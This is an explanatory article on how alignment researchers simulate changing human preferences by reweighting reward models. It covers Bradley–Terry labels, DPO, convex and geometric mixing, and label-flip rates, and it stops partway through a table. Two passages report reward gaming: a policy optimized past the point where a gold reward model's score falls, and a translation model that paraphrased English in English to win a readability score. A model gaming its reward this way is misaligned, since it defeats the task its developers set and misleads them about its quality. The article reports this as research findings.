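# Simulating a change in human preferences by reweighting reward models

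## Why do researchers invent preferences instead of collecting them?

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. It first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Then, in post-training, developers adjust it to give answers people like. Much of the data for post-training comes from people, or other models standing in for them, comparing two answers to the same request and marking the better one. The finished model suits the people who made those choices, at the time they made them. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, want to know whether the model will still serve people whose priorities have changed. They often study this without involving any new people. They take trained models that score answers, treat a weighted sum of the scores as what people want, and train a language model on choices generated from that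 sum. Then they change the weights and measure how the language model does.

### From choices to scores

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the better response. For example, suppose someone asks how to treat a mild burn. One answer is two sentences long, the other adds a paragraph on when to see a doctor, and the annotator picks the longer one. The label records which answer the annotator picked, but not how much better it was. Such comparisons are popular because a rater can often tell which answer is better without being able to write the ideal one, as Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory.

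A reward model is a trained model that gives a response to a prompt a numerical score meant to reflect how good people would find it. The usual link between scores and choices is a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write Δ for the score of the first response minus the score of the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer the first response with probability

σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)),

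where σ is the logistic function. If the longer burn answer scores 2.3 and the shorter one 1.3, then Δ = 1 and the longer answer wins about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. To train a reward model, developers adjust it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under this rule, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one).

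The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves it at 73%, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt. The rule is also an approximation, used because a computer can fit it to comparisons. Zhao points out that using it doesn't imply that human values really are a single number.

### From scores to a trained model

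The language model in training is called the policy, written π(y|x): the probability that it produces response y to prompt x. Training it simply to collect the highest scores works badly, because a reward model is reliable only on responses like those it learned from, and an unrestrained policy drifts towards odd responses that score well by mistake. Developers therefore keep the policy close to a starting model, the reference policy π_ref, and maximize

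average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

The best policy is the reference policy with its probabilities shifted towards high-scoring responses. Suppose the reference policy gives each of the two burn answers a 50% probability, and their scores differ by 1. With β = 1, the better answer's probability rises to 73%. With β = 10, it rises to only 52.5%, and with β = 0.1, the policy almost never produces the worse answer.

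Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses this solution to skip the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and the derivation takes three steps. Take logarithms of the solution and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, since it is a sum over every possible response. But Z(x) is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

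Δ = β log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)].

Finally, put this Δ into the Bradley–Terry model and ask for the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable. With y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

−E[ log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ) ].

The policy learns what people want only from the labels. If the model's later users would have labelled the pairs differently, the loss does not reflect that.

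### What counts as a preference shift

A preference shift is a difference between the preferences a model was trained on and those it is judged by. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) splits preference data into its sources. The prompt comes from a distribution of prompts, the two responses come from a policy, and the label comes from the probability that people prefer one response to the other. A preference shift changes that probability while the prompt and the two responses stay the same.

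A change in the prompts is different from a change in preferences. A model trained mostly on coding questions may do worse when it starts to receive medical ones, even though people would still judge any given pair of responses as they did before.

Random label noise is easier to confuse with a preference shift because it alters the label probabilities. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) simulates noise by switching each label with a fixed probability. If 80% of people prefer the first response and the switching rate is 20%, the first response wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. The majority is smaller, but it still favors the first response, as it would at any switching rate below one half. A population that has come to value brevity over thoroughness might prefer the first response only 30% of the time, and collecting more labels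 from the old population would never reveal that change.

Papers do not always distinguish noisy feedback from real differences of taste. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) calls both "preference-level shift" and reserves "group-level shift" for changes in how much each group of people contributes to the data. Under the definition used here, a changed mix of groups can also be a preference shift, because it can change how often the population as a whole prefers one response to the other, but noise alone is not a preference shift. A method's success with switched labels is therefore little evidence that it can handle changed priorities.

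Several research groups have tried to prepare models for such changes. Ordinary DPO minimizes the average loss on the training data. Robust DPO considers every data distribution within a chosen distance, or radius, of the training data and minimizes the loss on whichever is worst for the policy. These distributions form the ambiguity set. With a radius of zero, robust DPO is the same as ordinary DPO. A larger radius guards against more changes but somewhat lowers performance on the existing data. The protection also depends on what the set contains. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states, "The ambiguity set, not only its radius, defines the protected shift." Kim and colleagues object that if the set covers prompts and responses as well as labels, training guards against prompts hardly anyone would write. Xu and colleagues motivate their version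 by noting that preferences differ between regions and demographic groups and change with cultural trends. To test whether robust DPO protects against such changes, a researcher needs two sets of preferences and has to know how they differ.

### Why human labels are a poor test

The most direct way to study a change in preferences would be to collect labels from a group of people, train a model on them, wait until the group's priorities had changed, and collect labels again. The most obvious obstacle is cost. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a human-labelled pair at about $1.30, counting only the annotators' pay, compared with one to two cents for a pair that language models write and label. At $1.30 each, 100,000 human-labelled pairs cost $130,000, and collecting as many again for each new set of priorities would cost another $130,000.

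Even a well-funded survey would not give a detailed picture of any one person. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, but each person picked a favourite response to only 20 prompts. Twenty choices are not much evidence of what someone values, let alone of whether their values have changed. The responses on offer can also hide differences between people. Zhang and colleagues asked 21 language models for four responses to everyday prompts, and in 60 to 80% of cases none of the four expressed traditional values, or none expressed values of economic and physical security. An annotator who would prefer such a response cannot choose it when it isn't offered.

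More fundamentally, researchers never see true preferences, only labels that depend on them. Kim and colleagues call the true preference distribution "an idealized and inaccessible object". Among the reasons they give for labels straying from it is that the same annotator may judge the same thing differently on different days. Annotators also disagree with each other. In the study by Banerjee and colleagues, two authors who served as annotators agreed on 80% of 50 helpfulness comparisons and 60% of 50 summarization comparisons. An earlier helpfulness dataset from Anthropic had 63% agreement. So if a third of the labels changed in a second round, a researcher could not easily tell how much of the change came from new priorities and how much from ordinary inconsistency.

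People cannot adopt different priorities on request. An annotator can follow new instructions, but the labels then measure how well the annotator follows them. Researchers can instead wait for events in people's lives to change their priorities, but that is slow. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people through seven surveys over 13 weeks. Participants rated everyday preferences, such as food and daily rhythms, before and after events they had planned, but did not compare model responses. Of 470 such events, 17.5%, or roughly 80, changed preferences by the study's measure. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) tested a tool for collecting people's later judgments of language model answers, with eight participants over two weeks. *HorizonBench* used its survey to set the rate and size of changes in a simulation, and built its test from invented users. Li and colleagues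 chose invented users because a user's underlying state is never visible in a real conversation, so no one can establish from it which response is correct.

### The gold reward model

Researchers who work with preference pairs do something similar. They choose a reward model, called a gold reward model, and treat its scores as the true preferences during the experiment. It can label as many pairs as the experiment needs, gives the same answer every time, and can score responses that did not exist when training began. The experimenter can also decide when to replace it with a different gold reward model or a different weighting of several.

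*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) developed this method for another purpose, to measure what happens when a policy is optimized too hard against an imperfect reward model. Repeatedly checking the policy's responses against human judgment was too expensive, so the researchers replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. When they optimized a policy against a smaller model, the gold model's score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the setup leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people actually want. They also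 noted that the results might not carry over to real settings, for instance because reward models tend to resemble one another. The gold model stayed the same throughout, so the experiment did not simulate a change in preferences.

Researchers still regularly use the method for its original purpose. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs, to learn how the achievable gain grows with the amount of preference data. In one check, they labelled the same pairs twice, once by always choosing the higher score and once by drawing each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. The two sets of labels disagreed on 33.6% of pairs, although the invented preferences behind them were identical. With human labels, a disagreement that large could easily be mistaken for a change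 of mind.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) use a gold evaluator with 32 billion parameters that picks the better of two stories instead of scoring each one. They trained it on pairs ranked by Reddit votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. That figure is for stories written by people, not for the stories that policies produce later in training. They therefore present their main ranking of training methods as relative to this evaluator, not as a finding about human judgments of quality. The same caution applies to any experiment with a gold reward model.

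Work on robust DPO also uses invented preferences. Kim and colleagues used a reward model, Eurus 7B, to define the true preferences at test time and switched some of the training labels to test resistance to noise. Xu and colleagues went further and changed the preferences themselves. They generated training labels with one reward model, ArmoRM, and evaluated the trained policies on different reward objectives. This simulates a change in people's priorities between training and test, and the researchers knew both sets of priorities because they had picked them.

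## How is a change of priorities built from reward models?

Xu and colleagues could change the invented priorities between training and test because they had assembled them from separate scores. The usual recipe takes two gold reward models, r1 and r2, that score different qualities, and combines them into a mixed reward:

r_α = α·r1 + (1−α)·r2.

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. If r1 measures thoroughness and r2 measures brevity, α = 0.9 describes people who mostly want thorough answers, and α = 0.1 describes people who mostly want short ones. The experimenter labels the training pairs using a training weight α0 and judges the finished policy using a different test weight. The formula does not specify what the scores measure or how they become labels, and both choices affect what kind of change the experiment simulates.

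### A worked experiment

A small experiment by Xu and colleagues includes every step of building a change of priorities from reward models. It uses the Emotion dataset, which contains short English social-media posts, each labeled with the emotion it expresses. The researchers trained a classifier that gives a text five scores between 0 and 1, one each for sadness, joy, love, anger and fear. They used the anger score as r1 and the fear score as r2. The design only needs two qualities that a model can measure easily and that people could in principle value differently, so it works even though few people want an assistant to sound angry or afraid.

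The policy was GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The researchers first trained it to imitate the posts and used the result as the reference policy. They then prompted the reference policy with the first four tokens (words or pieces of words) of each post and had it write two completions of up to 64 new tokens each. It wrote the two completions independently, so the choice of α did not affect which responses were paired.

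Next, the classifier scores both completions. Suppose the first gets 0.7 for anger and 0.2 for fear, and the second gets 0.1 for anger and 0.6 for fear. The training weight on anger in this experiment was α0 = 0.1, so fear counted nine times as much. The first completion's mixed reward is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.25, and the second's is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.55. This invented population therefore prefers the second completion, and the label should favor it. After labelling all the pairs this way, the researchers trained the policy on them, once with ordinary DPO and once with each of their robust variants.

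The test of a trained policy computes the average mixed reward of its completions for values of the weight α from 0 to 1. At α = 0.1, the test uses the same priorities as the training labels. At α = 0.9, the first completion in the example would score 0.65 and the second 0.15, so the label on that pair would flip. The policy gets no information about the new weight, and the prompts and the classifier stay the same.

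Jian and Yang built a similar experiment around anger and fear with more recent models, training at α0 = 0.2 and testing at α = 0.8. Their test differs in that they use the new weight to label pairs of existing responses and count how often the policy ranks the preferred one higher, instead of scoring what the policy writes.

### Where the scores come from

An emotion classifier takes little compute to train, and its scores have a fixed range. Each post in the Emotion dataset has only one label, so single posts give a classifier no examples of text labelled both angry and fearful. Xu and colleagues therefore joined up to three random posts and merged their labels. They dropped a sixth emotion, surprise, because too few posts had that label. The classifier was 84% accurate on test data. The weakness of this source is that completing four-word fragments in a more or less fearful tone is unlike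 anything people ask of an assistant, and it doesn't involve the conflicts that come up in answering a medical question.

ArmoRM, a reward model released in 2024, is closer to ordinary use. It works in two stages. The first is trained to predict 19 kinds of rating from existing datasets, and it gives every response a score for each. Five of these ratings come from HelpSteer, a dataset of assistant responses rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Others cover honesty, truthfulness, safety, and the style and readability of code. The original ratings used different scales, so ArmoRM's developers converted them all to run from 0 to 1. The scores are predictions from a linear regression, so they can fall slightly outside that range.

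The second stage combines the 19 scores into one. A small network takes the prompt, but not the response, as input and assigns a weight to each score. It can therefore give safety more weight for a question about a dangerous chemical than for a request to tidy up some code. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. ArmoRM's final score is the weighted sum, after a correction that keeps long responses from scoring well merely for being long.

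In their second experiment, Xu and colleagues used only the first stage. They picked pairs of scores, such as truthfulness and complexity, and gave both the same weight on every prompt. The policy was a Llama model with about a billion parameters, and the prompts came from HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer. In some tests, they moved the weight from 0.5 towards 0 or 1. In others, they judged the policy by scores not used in its training, such as coherence for a policy trained on truthfulness and complexity. The second kind of test is also a reweighting if the priorities are treated as a list of 19 weights, 17 of which were zero during training.

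Another test scores the policies with ArmoRM's final score, whose weights vary from prompt to prompt, so the change in priorities can be large for one question and small for the next. This seems more realistic than a single α, because people don't care equally about safety in every conversation. But it is harder to interpret, because no single number describes how much the priorities have changed.

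A third source is a pair of reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The two can conflict because the most helpful reply to a dangerous request may also be the most harmful. HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic released in 2022, has separate comparisons for each quality, so a researcher can train a reward model on each part and mix their scores. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, repeat both designs above and add a test on HH-RLHF. They describe it as a test of how well a policy carries over to a new domain.

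A single reward model trained on all of HH-RLHF would be no use for reweighting, because its score would already mix several priorities, and an experimenter cannot change their proportions without first separating them. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) points out that an annotator considers helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together but records only which response is better. In that paper, ten language models trained on the whole dataset predicted the annotators' choices only moderately well, all scoring below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Giving the models four extra signals (the response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how similar it was to the prompt) raised the best result to 0.84.

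Scores from separate reward models may not vary by the same amount. If helpfulness scores spread four times as widely as harmlessness scores, a weight of α = 0.5 gives helpfulness four times the influence, just as α = 0.8 would if the spreads were equal. Researchers therefore have to put the scores on a common scale before they can interpret α as a measure of priorities. This is less of a problem with the emotion classifier because its scores all run from 0 to 1, though one emotion's scores may still vary more than another's.

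### Adding scores or multiplying them

The formula r_α = α·r1 + (1−α)·r2 is called convex mixing. Xu and colleagues also tried geometric mixing, which multiplies the scores after raising each to the power of its weight:

r_α = r1^α · r2^(1−α).

The two rules agree when α is 0 or 1, but they treat a very low score differently. Suppose one answer to the burn question is detailed and useful but includes a dangerous step, while another is mediocre throughout. With equal weights on helpfulness and safety, the mixed rewards are:

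| | Helpfulness | Safety | Convex mix | Geometric mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed but dangerous | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.455 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Convex mixing favors the dangerous answer because its high helpfulness makes up for its lack of safety. Geometric mixing favors the mediocre answer by a wide margin. Even with a perfect helpfulness score of 1, the dangerous answer would score only 0.1, the square root of 0.01. Convex mixing describes people who will give up any amount of one quality for enough of another, while geometric mixing describes people who insist on at least a little of both.

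The mixing rule also changes how far priorities must move before the label on this pair flips. People prefer the dangerous answer once the weight on helpfulness exceeds 0.44 under convex mixing, or 0.82 under geometric mixing. The same move from α = 0.3 to α = 0.7 would therefore flip the label under convex mixing but not under geometric mixing.

Geometric mixing needs scores with a meaningful zero. A fractional power of a negative number is generally not a real number, and many reward models give negative scores. Adding a constant can make all the scores positive, but it can also change which answer is preferred. If the experimenter adds 10 to every score in the table, the geometric mix becomes about 10.45 for the dangerous answer and 10.40 for the mediocre one, which reverses the preference. Adding a constant doesn't affect preferences under convex mixing, because the constant cancels when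 two answers are compared. Geometric mixing suits the emotion classifier, whose scores are always positive, but it would give arbitrary results with reward models trained only on comparisons.

### From mixed scores to labels

Once every response has a mixed score, the experimenter can turn the scores into labels by sampling each label from the Bradley–Terry model, with Δ now the difference between the mixed scores. This imitates people who are sometimes inconsistent, or who disagree with one another. Alternatively, the experimenter can always prefer the response with the higher score, which imitates a population that never makes a mistake, however small the difference.

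With scores between 0 and 1, sampling produces very noisy labels. Both mixing rules keep the mixed score in the same range, so Δ cannot exceed 1. Even if one response scores 1 on both qualities and the other scores 0 on both, the better response is preferred with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so about 27% of sampled labels would be wrong on average. Realistic pairs are much closer. In the anger and fear example, the mixed scores were 0.25 and 0.55, so the better completion is preferred with probability σ(0.3), or about 57%. It would take well over a hundred labels to distinguish that from a coin toss. ArmoRM's first-stage scores have the same problem. The averages that Xu and colleagues plot for mixed ArmoRM rewards lie roughly between 0.15 and 0.55, and if two responses' scores differ by 0.1, a sampled label would be right 52.5% of the time.

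An experimenter can reduce the noise by multiplying the scores by a constant before sampling. With a factor of 10, the 57% in the example becomes 95%. The constant is an important assumption about how consistently the invented people act on their priorities.

The two kinds of labels also train the policy towards different goals. Suppose the first response in a pair wins with probability p. The average DPO loss on that pair is lowest when the score difference implied by the policy, meaning β times the difference in log-ratios from the DPO loss, equals

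log(p / (1−p)).

If the labels come from the Bradley–Terry model, this equals Δ, so an ideal policy learns how much better one response is than the other. In the example, with β = 0.1 (the value Xu and colleagues used), the policy should multiply the reference policy's odds of the better completion by e³, or about 20. If the higher score always wins, p is 1 and the expression is infinite. Jian and Yang derive this for ordinary DPO, showing that when the labels never vary, the loss keeps falling as the policy's preference for the winner grows. A difference of 0.01 in the mixed scores then has as much effect on the policy as a difference of 0.9, and in practice the policy's change is limited by when training ends.

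It is unclear whether Xu and colleagues sampled the labels in their emotion experiment or always preferred the completion with the higher mixed reward. In the main text, they write that they assigned labels using the Bradley–Terry model with the mixed reward at the training weight, which implies sampling. In the appendix, they write that the preferred completion depended on "a mixed metric derived from the predicted rewards", which sounds more like picking the higher score but could also describe sampling. Anyone repeating the experiment can settle this by checking the labelling step in the published code. If the labels were sampled, the experiment would test resistance to heavy label noise as well as to changed priorities.

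Jian and Yang sample eight completions for each prompt, score them all, and pair the best with the worst. They discard near-ties, pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.02. Xu and colleagues use the best and worst of ten responses, ranked by ArmoRM's final score. They test the trained policies on general benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and reasoning, so their experiment doesn't change the weights.

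Pairing the best response with the worst makes the labels clearer. If scores followed a normal distribution, the best and worst of eight responses would be about two and a half times as far apart, on average, as two random ones. But the weight then determines which responses enter the data as well as which one wins. At α0 = 0.2, the best completion is probably a fearful one, while at α = 0.8, a different completion of the same prompt might be best. Picking new best and worst responses for the test therefore changes the pairs along with the preferences. To isolate a preference shift, the experimenter has to keep the old pairs and relabel them.

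Labels aren't strictly necessary, since the experimenter already has the scores. Sahu and Wells build on REBEL, a training method that uses score differences directly. In each round, the current policy generates two responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. Training then adjusts the policy to minimize the squared error between the change in its log-ratio and Δ. This avoids the noise from sampling labels and preserves the size of each difference. But it departs further from the situation the experiment is meant to represent, because human annotators usually reveal only which response they prefer.

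### Changing the rewards or changing the people

A mixed reward describes a population in which everyone weighs the same qualities in the same way. A population's preferences can also change when its mix of people changes, even if nobody's own priorities do. The two cases can lead to different labels from the same reward models.

Take the burn question again, with r1 for thoroughness and r2 for brevity. Suppose the longer answer is far more thorough, Δ1 = 4, and somewhat worse on brevity, Δ2 = −1. If everyone gives thoroughness a weight of 0.3, the mixed score difference is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5, and the longer answer wins with probability σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62. Now suppose instead that 30% of people care only about thoroughness and 70% care only about brevity. The longer answer wins with probability

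0.3 × σ(4) + 0.7 × σ(−1) ≈ 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.27 ≈ 0.48.

The majority prefers a different answer in each calculation, although both use the same reward models and the number 0.3. In the mixed reward, the large advantage in thoroughness outweighs the small disadvantage in brevity. In the divided population, the strength of a preference matters less, because people who care about thoroughness already choose the longer answer 98% of the time and an even larger advantage could add only two percentage points.

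With these numbers, a majority prefers the longer answer under the mixed reward once α exceeds 0.2. In the divided population, a majority prefers it only if more than 32% of people care about thoroughness. Between those values, the two constructions give different majority preferences.

Changing α in the mixed reward represents a shift in everyone's priorities. For example, after news reports about harmful medical advice, all of a service's users might care more about safety. Changing the proportions represents a change in who uses the service, as when it launches in a new country and people there soon outnumber the original users. Real populations may change in both ways, and a researcher can simulate this by giving each invented user separate weights and then changing how those weights are distributed.

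The distinction also affects what a policy can learn. When 48% of labels favor the longer answer, DPO treats the pair as nearly a tie, even though nobody in the divided population is close to indifferent. Most would prefer a clearly shorter answer, and a sizeable minority would almost always choose a clearly more thorough one. A mixed reward with a score difference near zero would produce the same labels from people who barely care which answer they get.

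For the emotion classifier, the two constructions give almost the same sampled labels. The logistic function is close to a straight line between −1 and 1, so averaging the scores before applying it gives nearly the same result as averaging the probabilities afterward. If all the scores lie between 0 and 1, the two probabilities for any pair differ by less than one percentage point. An experiment that samples labels from such scores cannot show whether a method handles one kind of change better than the other. The difference matters when scores can be several points apart, or when each person always chooses the response that scores higher for them. In the burn example with perfectly consistent people, the mixed reward would favor the longer answer every time, while the divided population would favor it only 30% of the time.

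Researchers do not always distinguish a change in the population from a change in how a single score weights its rewards. Xu and colleagues motivate their work with a training population that mostly follows one preference model and a test population that prefers another, which is closer to a change in the population. Their emotion experiment, however, mixes the two rewards within a single score.

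Jian and Yang do separate the two in their theory. They divide the data into groups, each with its own prompts and preferences, and distinguish three levels at which the data can shift. Their emotion experiment simulates each level separately, and then all three at once:

| Level | What changes | How the experiment changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Group | The share of the data that comes from each group | Six groups go from 40, 25, 15, 10, 7 and 3% of the data to equal shares |
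| Prompt | The prompts within a group | A synonym replaces at most one word in each prompt |
| Preference | The probability that a group prefers one response to the other | The weight on anger rises from 0.2 to 0.8 |

In this scheme, reweighting the rewards is a preference-level shift, and changing the makeup of the population is a group-level shift. Because the Emotion dataset doesn't record who belongs to which group, Jian and Yang used an algorithm to sort the prompts and responses into six clusters of similar text. They labeled all six using the same mixed reward, with a weight of 0.2 on anger, so the experiment doesn't simulate groups of people with different tastes. Giving each cluster an equal share isn't a preference shift by the definition used here, because it changes how common each kind of text is but not which response is preferred in any given pair.

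A small modification would simulate a changed population. For each training pair, the experimenter would pick r1 with probability 0.3 and r2 otherwise, and label the pair using only that reward model. For the test, the experimenter would raise the probability of picking r1 to, say, 0.7 and leave both reward models unchanged.

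## How far does a change of weights move the labels?

The number of labels that change when α moves from 0.1 to 0.9 depends on the two gold reward models. If they rank every pair of responses the same way, no change of weight, even one this large, can alter which response has the higher mixed reward. If they usually rank pairs in opposite ways, a much smaller move can flip a large share of the labels.

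### When a label flips

Suppose the experimenter always prefers the response with the higher mixed reward. Write Δ1 and Δ2 for the score differences under r1 and r2. The difference in mixed reward is then

Δ_α = α·Δ1 + (1−α)·Δ2.

If Δ1 and Δ2 have the same sign, Δ_α has that sign at every weight, so the label cannot flip. If they have opposite signs, Δ_α crosses zero exactly once, at

α* = |Δ2| / (|Δ1| + |Δ2|).

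The label flips when the training weight and the test weight lie on opposite sides of α*.

For the two completions in the earlier anger and fear example, Δ1 = 0.6, Δ2 = −0.4 and α* = 0.4. Moving the weight on anger from 0.1 to 0.3 does not change the label, but moving it from 0.3 to 0.5 flips it. If the two completions had been almost equally angry, with Δ1 = 0.02, α* would be about 0.95, and even a move from 0.1 to 0.9 would not flip the label. The same formula applies to geometric mixing, with differences between the logarithms of the scores in place of Δ1 and Δ2.

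Sampling the labels from the Bradley–Terry model makes flips harder to detect. In the first example, people prefer the angrier completion 43% of the time at α = 0.1 and 62% of the time at α = 0.9. If the experimenter draws one label at each weight, the two labels differ 52% of the time, but two labels drawn at α = 0.1 differ 49% of the time. Counting changed labels in sampled data mostly measures noise, so counting the pairs in which the higher-scoring response changes is better.

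### From one pair to a whole dataset

Each pair can be plotted as a point, with Δ1 on the horizontal axis and Δ2 on the vertical axis. For any weight, a straight line through the origin separates the pairs whose first response wins from those whose second response wins. Changing the weight rotates the line and flips the labels of the pairs it passes over.

If the score differences are jointly normal with mean zero, the share of labels that flip is

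arccos(c) / π,

where c is the correlation between the mixed differences at the two weights. Suppose Δ1 and Δ2 have equal variances, and call the correlation between them ρ. For the move from α = 0.1 to α = 0.9,

c = (0.18 + 0.82ρ) / (0.82 + 0.18ρ).

When the rewards are uncorrelated, c is about 0.22 and 43% of labels flip. In the plot, the points form a round cloud and the line turns 77 degrees out of a possible 180. When the rewards have a correlation of 0.8, c rises to 0.87 and only 17% of labels flip. With a correlation of −0.5, c is −0.32 and 60% flip.

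| Correlation between Δ1 and Δ2 | Pairs on which the rewards disagree | Flips, α from 0.1 to 0.9 | Flips, α from 0.2 to 0.8 | Flips, α from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 67% | 60% | 51% | 33% |
| 0 | 50% | 43% | 34% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 17% | 13% | 10% |

The second column is an upper limit on how many labels can flip, since a label can flip only if the rewards disagree on that pair. Changing the weight from 0.1 to 0.9 when the rewards are strongly correlated flips fewer labels than changing it from 0.5 to 1 when they are uncorrelated.

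These figures are illustrative, because real scores may not be normal. The assumption of mean zero is harmless, since the experimenter can shuffle which response comes first, but the assumption of normality matters more. Suppose r2 measures safety, and both responses are equally safe on 80% of prompts. The labels on those prompts depend only on r1, so they never flip. If the rewards are still uncorrelated with equal variances over the whole dataset, the formula predicts that 43% of labels flip. But if the score differences on the other 20% of prompts are normal, the true figure is about 8%. Anyone who has the scores can avoid this problem by relabelling the training pairs at the new weight and counting the flips.

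### A weight is not an importance

The table also assumes that the two rewards vary equally, but a wider spread has the same effect as a larger weight. If r1's score differences spread five times as widely as r2's, then at α = 0.1 r1 has a ninth of r2's weight but contributes more than half as much to the mixed reward (0.1 × 5 = 0.5, compared with 0.9 × 1 = 0.9). The two have equal influence at α = 1/6, and at α = 0.9 r1 has 45 times as much influence as r2.

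Scale also affects how many labels flip. If the reward differences are uncorrelated and normally distributed with equal spreads, moving α from 0.5 to 0.9 flips 21% of labels. If r1's spread is five times as wide as r2's, the same move flips only 6%, because r1 already determined most of the labels at α = 0.5. If r2's spread is five times as wide as r1's, the move flips 28%.

The same problem affects training methods that add up several rewards. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) studied it in GRPO, which has the policy write several responses to a prompt and reinforces those with an above-average total reward. They derived a formula for how strongly each reward correlates with the training signal. For two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the values they used in a simulation, the formula gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98. They also trained a Llama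 model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The model eventually stopped using Japanese characters. In one example, it paraphrased the English text in English and scored 0.99 for readability.

Putting scores on a common range doesn't remove the problem, because one of them may rarely leave the interval from 0.6 to 0.7.

### What standardization leaves unsolved

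The usual remedy is to standardize each reward by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Under convex mixing, only the division affects the labels. The division gives equally weighted rewards equal influence, at least when there are two. *DVAO* (2026) describes a weighted sum of the raw rewards as the usual practice in multi-reward training, although some methods, including that of Ichihara and colleagues, standardize each reward first.

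The experimenter still has to choose which standard deviation to use. A safety score might vary greatly between prompts but hardly at all between two answers to the same prompt, and only the second kind of variation affects labels. Ichihara and colleagues standardize separately within each prompt's group of responses. This keeps the ranking of responses the same when a reward's units change, but it can inflate trivial differences. If eight answers to a question about pancakes differ in safety by at most 0.01, standardizing within the prompt makes those differences count as much as the gap between safe and dangerous answers to a question about explosives. To simulate people's priorities, it is therefore better to divide each reward by a single constant, computed from the score differences between answers to the same prompt across the whole dataset.

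That constant depends on the responses as well as the reward model. A reference policy that rarely writes anything unsafe produces a small standard deviation in the safety scores, and dividing by it makes each difference in safety count for more. With another reference policy, the same α would describe people with different priorities. The experimenter should therefore calculate the constants once, before training, and use them for both the labels and the test.

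With more than two rewards, correlation between them causes a further difficulty. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three rewards. The first two have a correlation of 0.98, and the third is only weakly related to either but varies about nine times as much. In the raw sum, the third reward's variance makes up 91% of the total. Standardizing removes that dominance, but by the formula from Ichihara and colleagues, the sum now correlates 0.90 with each of the first two rewards and only 0.53 with the third, because the quality that the first two measure is counted twice. This could easily happen with ArmoRM, whose 19 scores include two for helpfulness, learned from different datasets.

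Another option is to replace scores with ranks, which stay the same when the scale is stretched. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, use a smoothed version of ranks to choose which weights to train on, but train the policy on the raw weighted sum. Pure ranks discard the size of each difference, so a slightly careless answer and a lethal one can end up one place apart.

None of these methods can establish whether people would trade one standard deviation of helpfulness for one of safety, because the scores contain no information about that.

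### How much do helpfulness and safety disagree?

The oldest evidence suggests that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict strongly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper behind the HH-RLHF dataset, reports training reward models on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Models trained on only one kind scored far below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, when tested on the other. This means they usually chose the response that annotators had rejected.

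Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, examined this conflict in more detail. They trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF, using three sizes each of two language-model families, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. Some learned only from the helpfulness comparisons, some only from the harmlessness comparisons, and some from both. The researchers then tested how often each kind gave the better response a higher score. The average accuracies on four of the tests were:

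| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Refusing offensive requests | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
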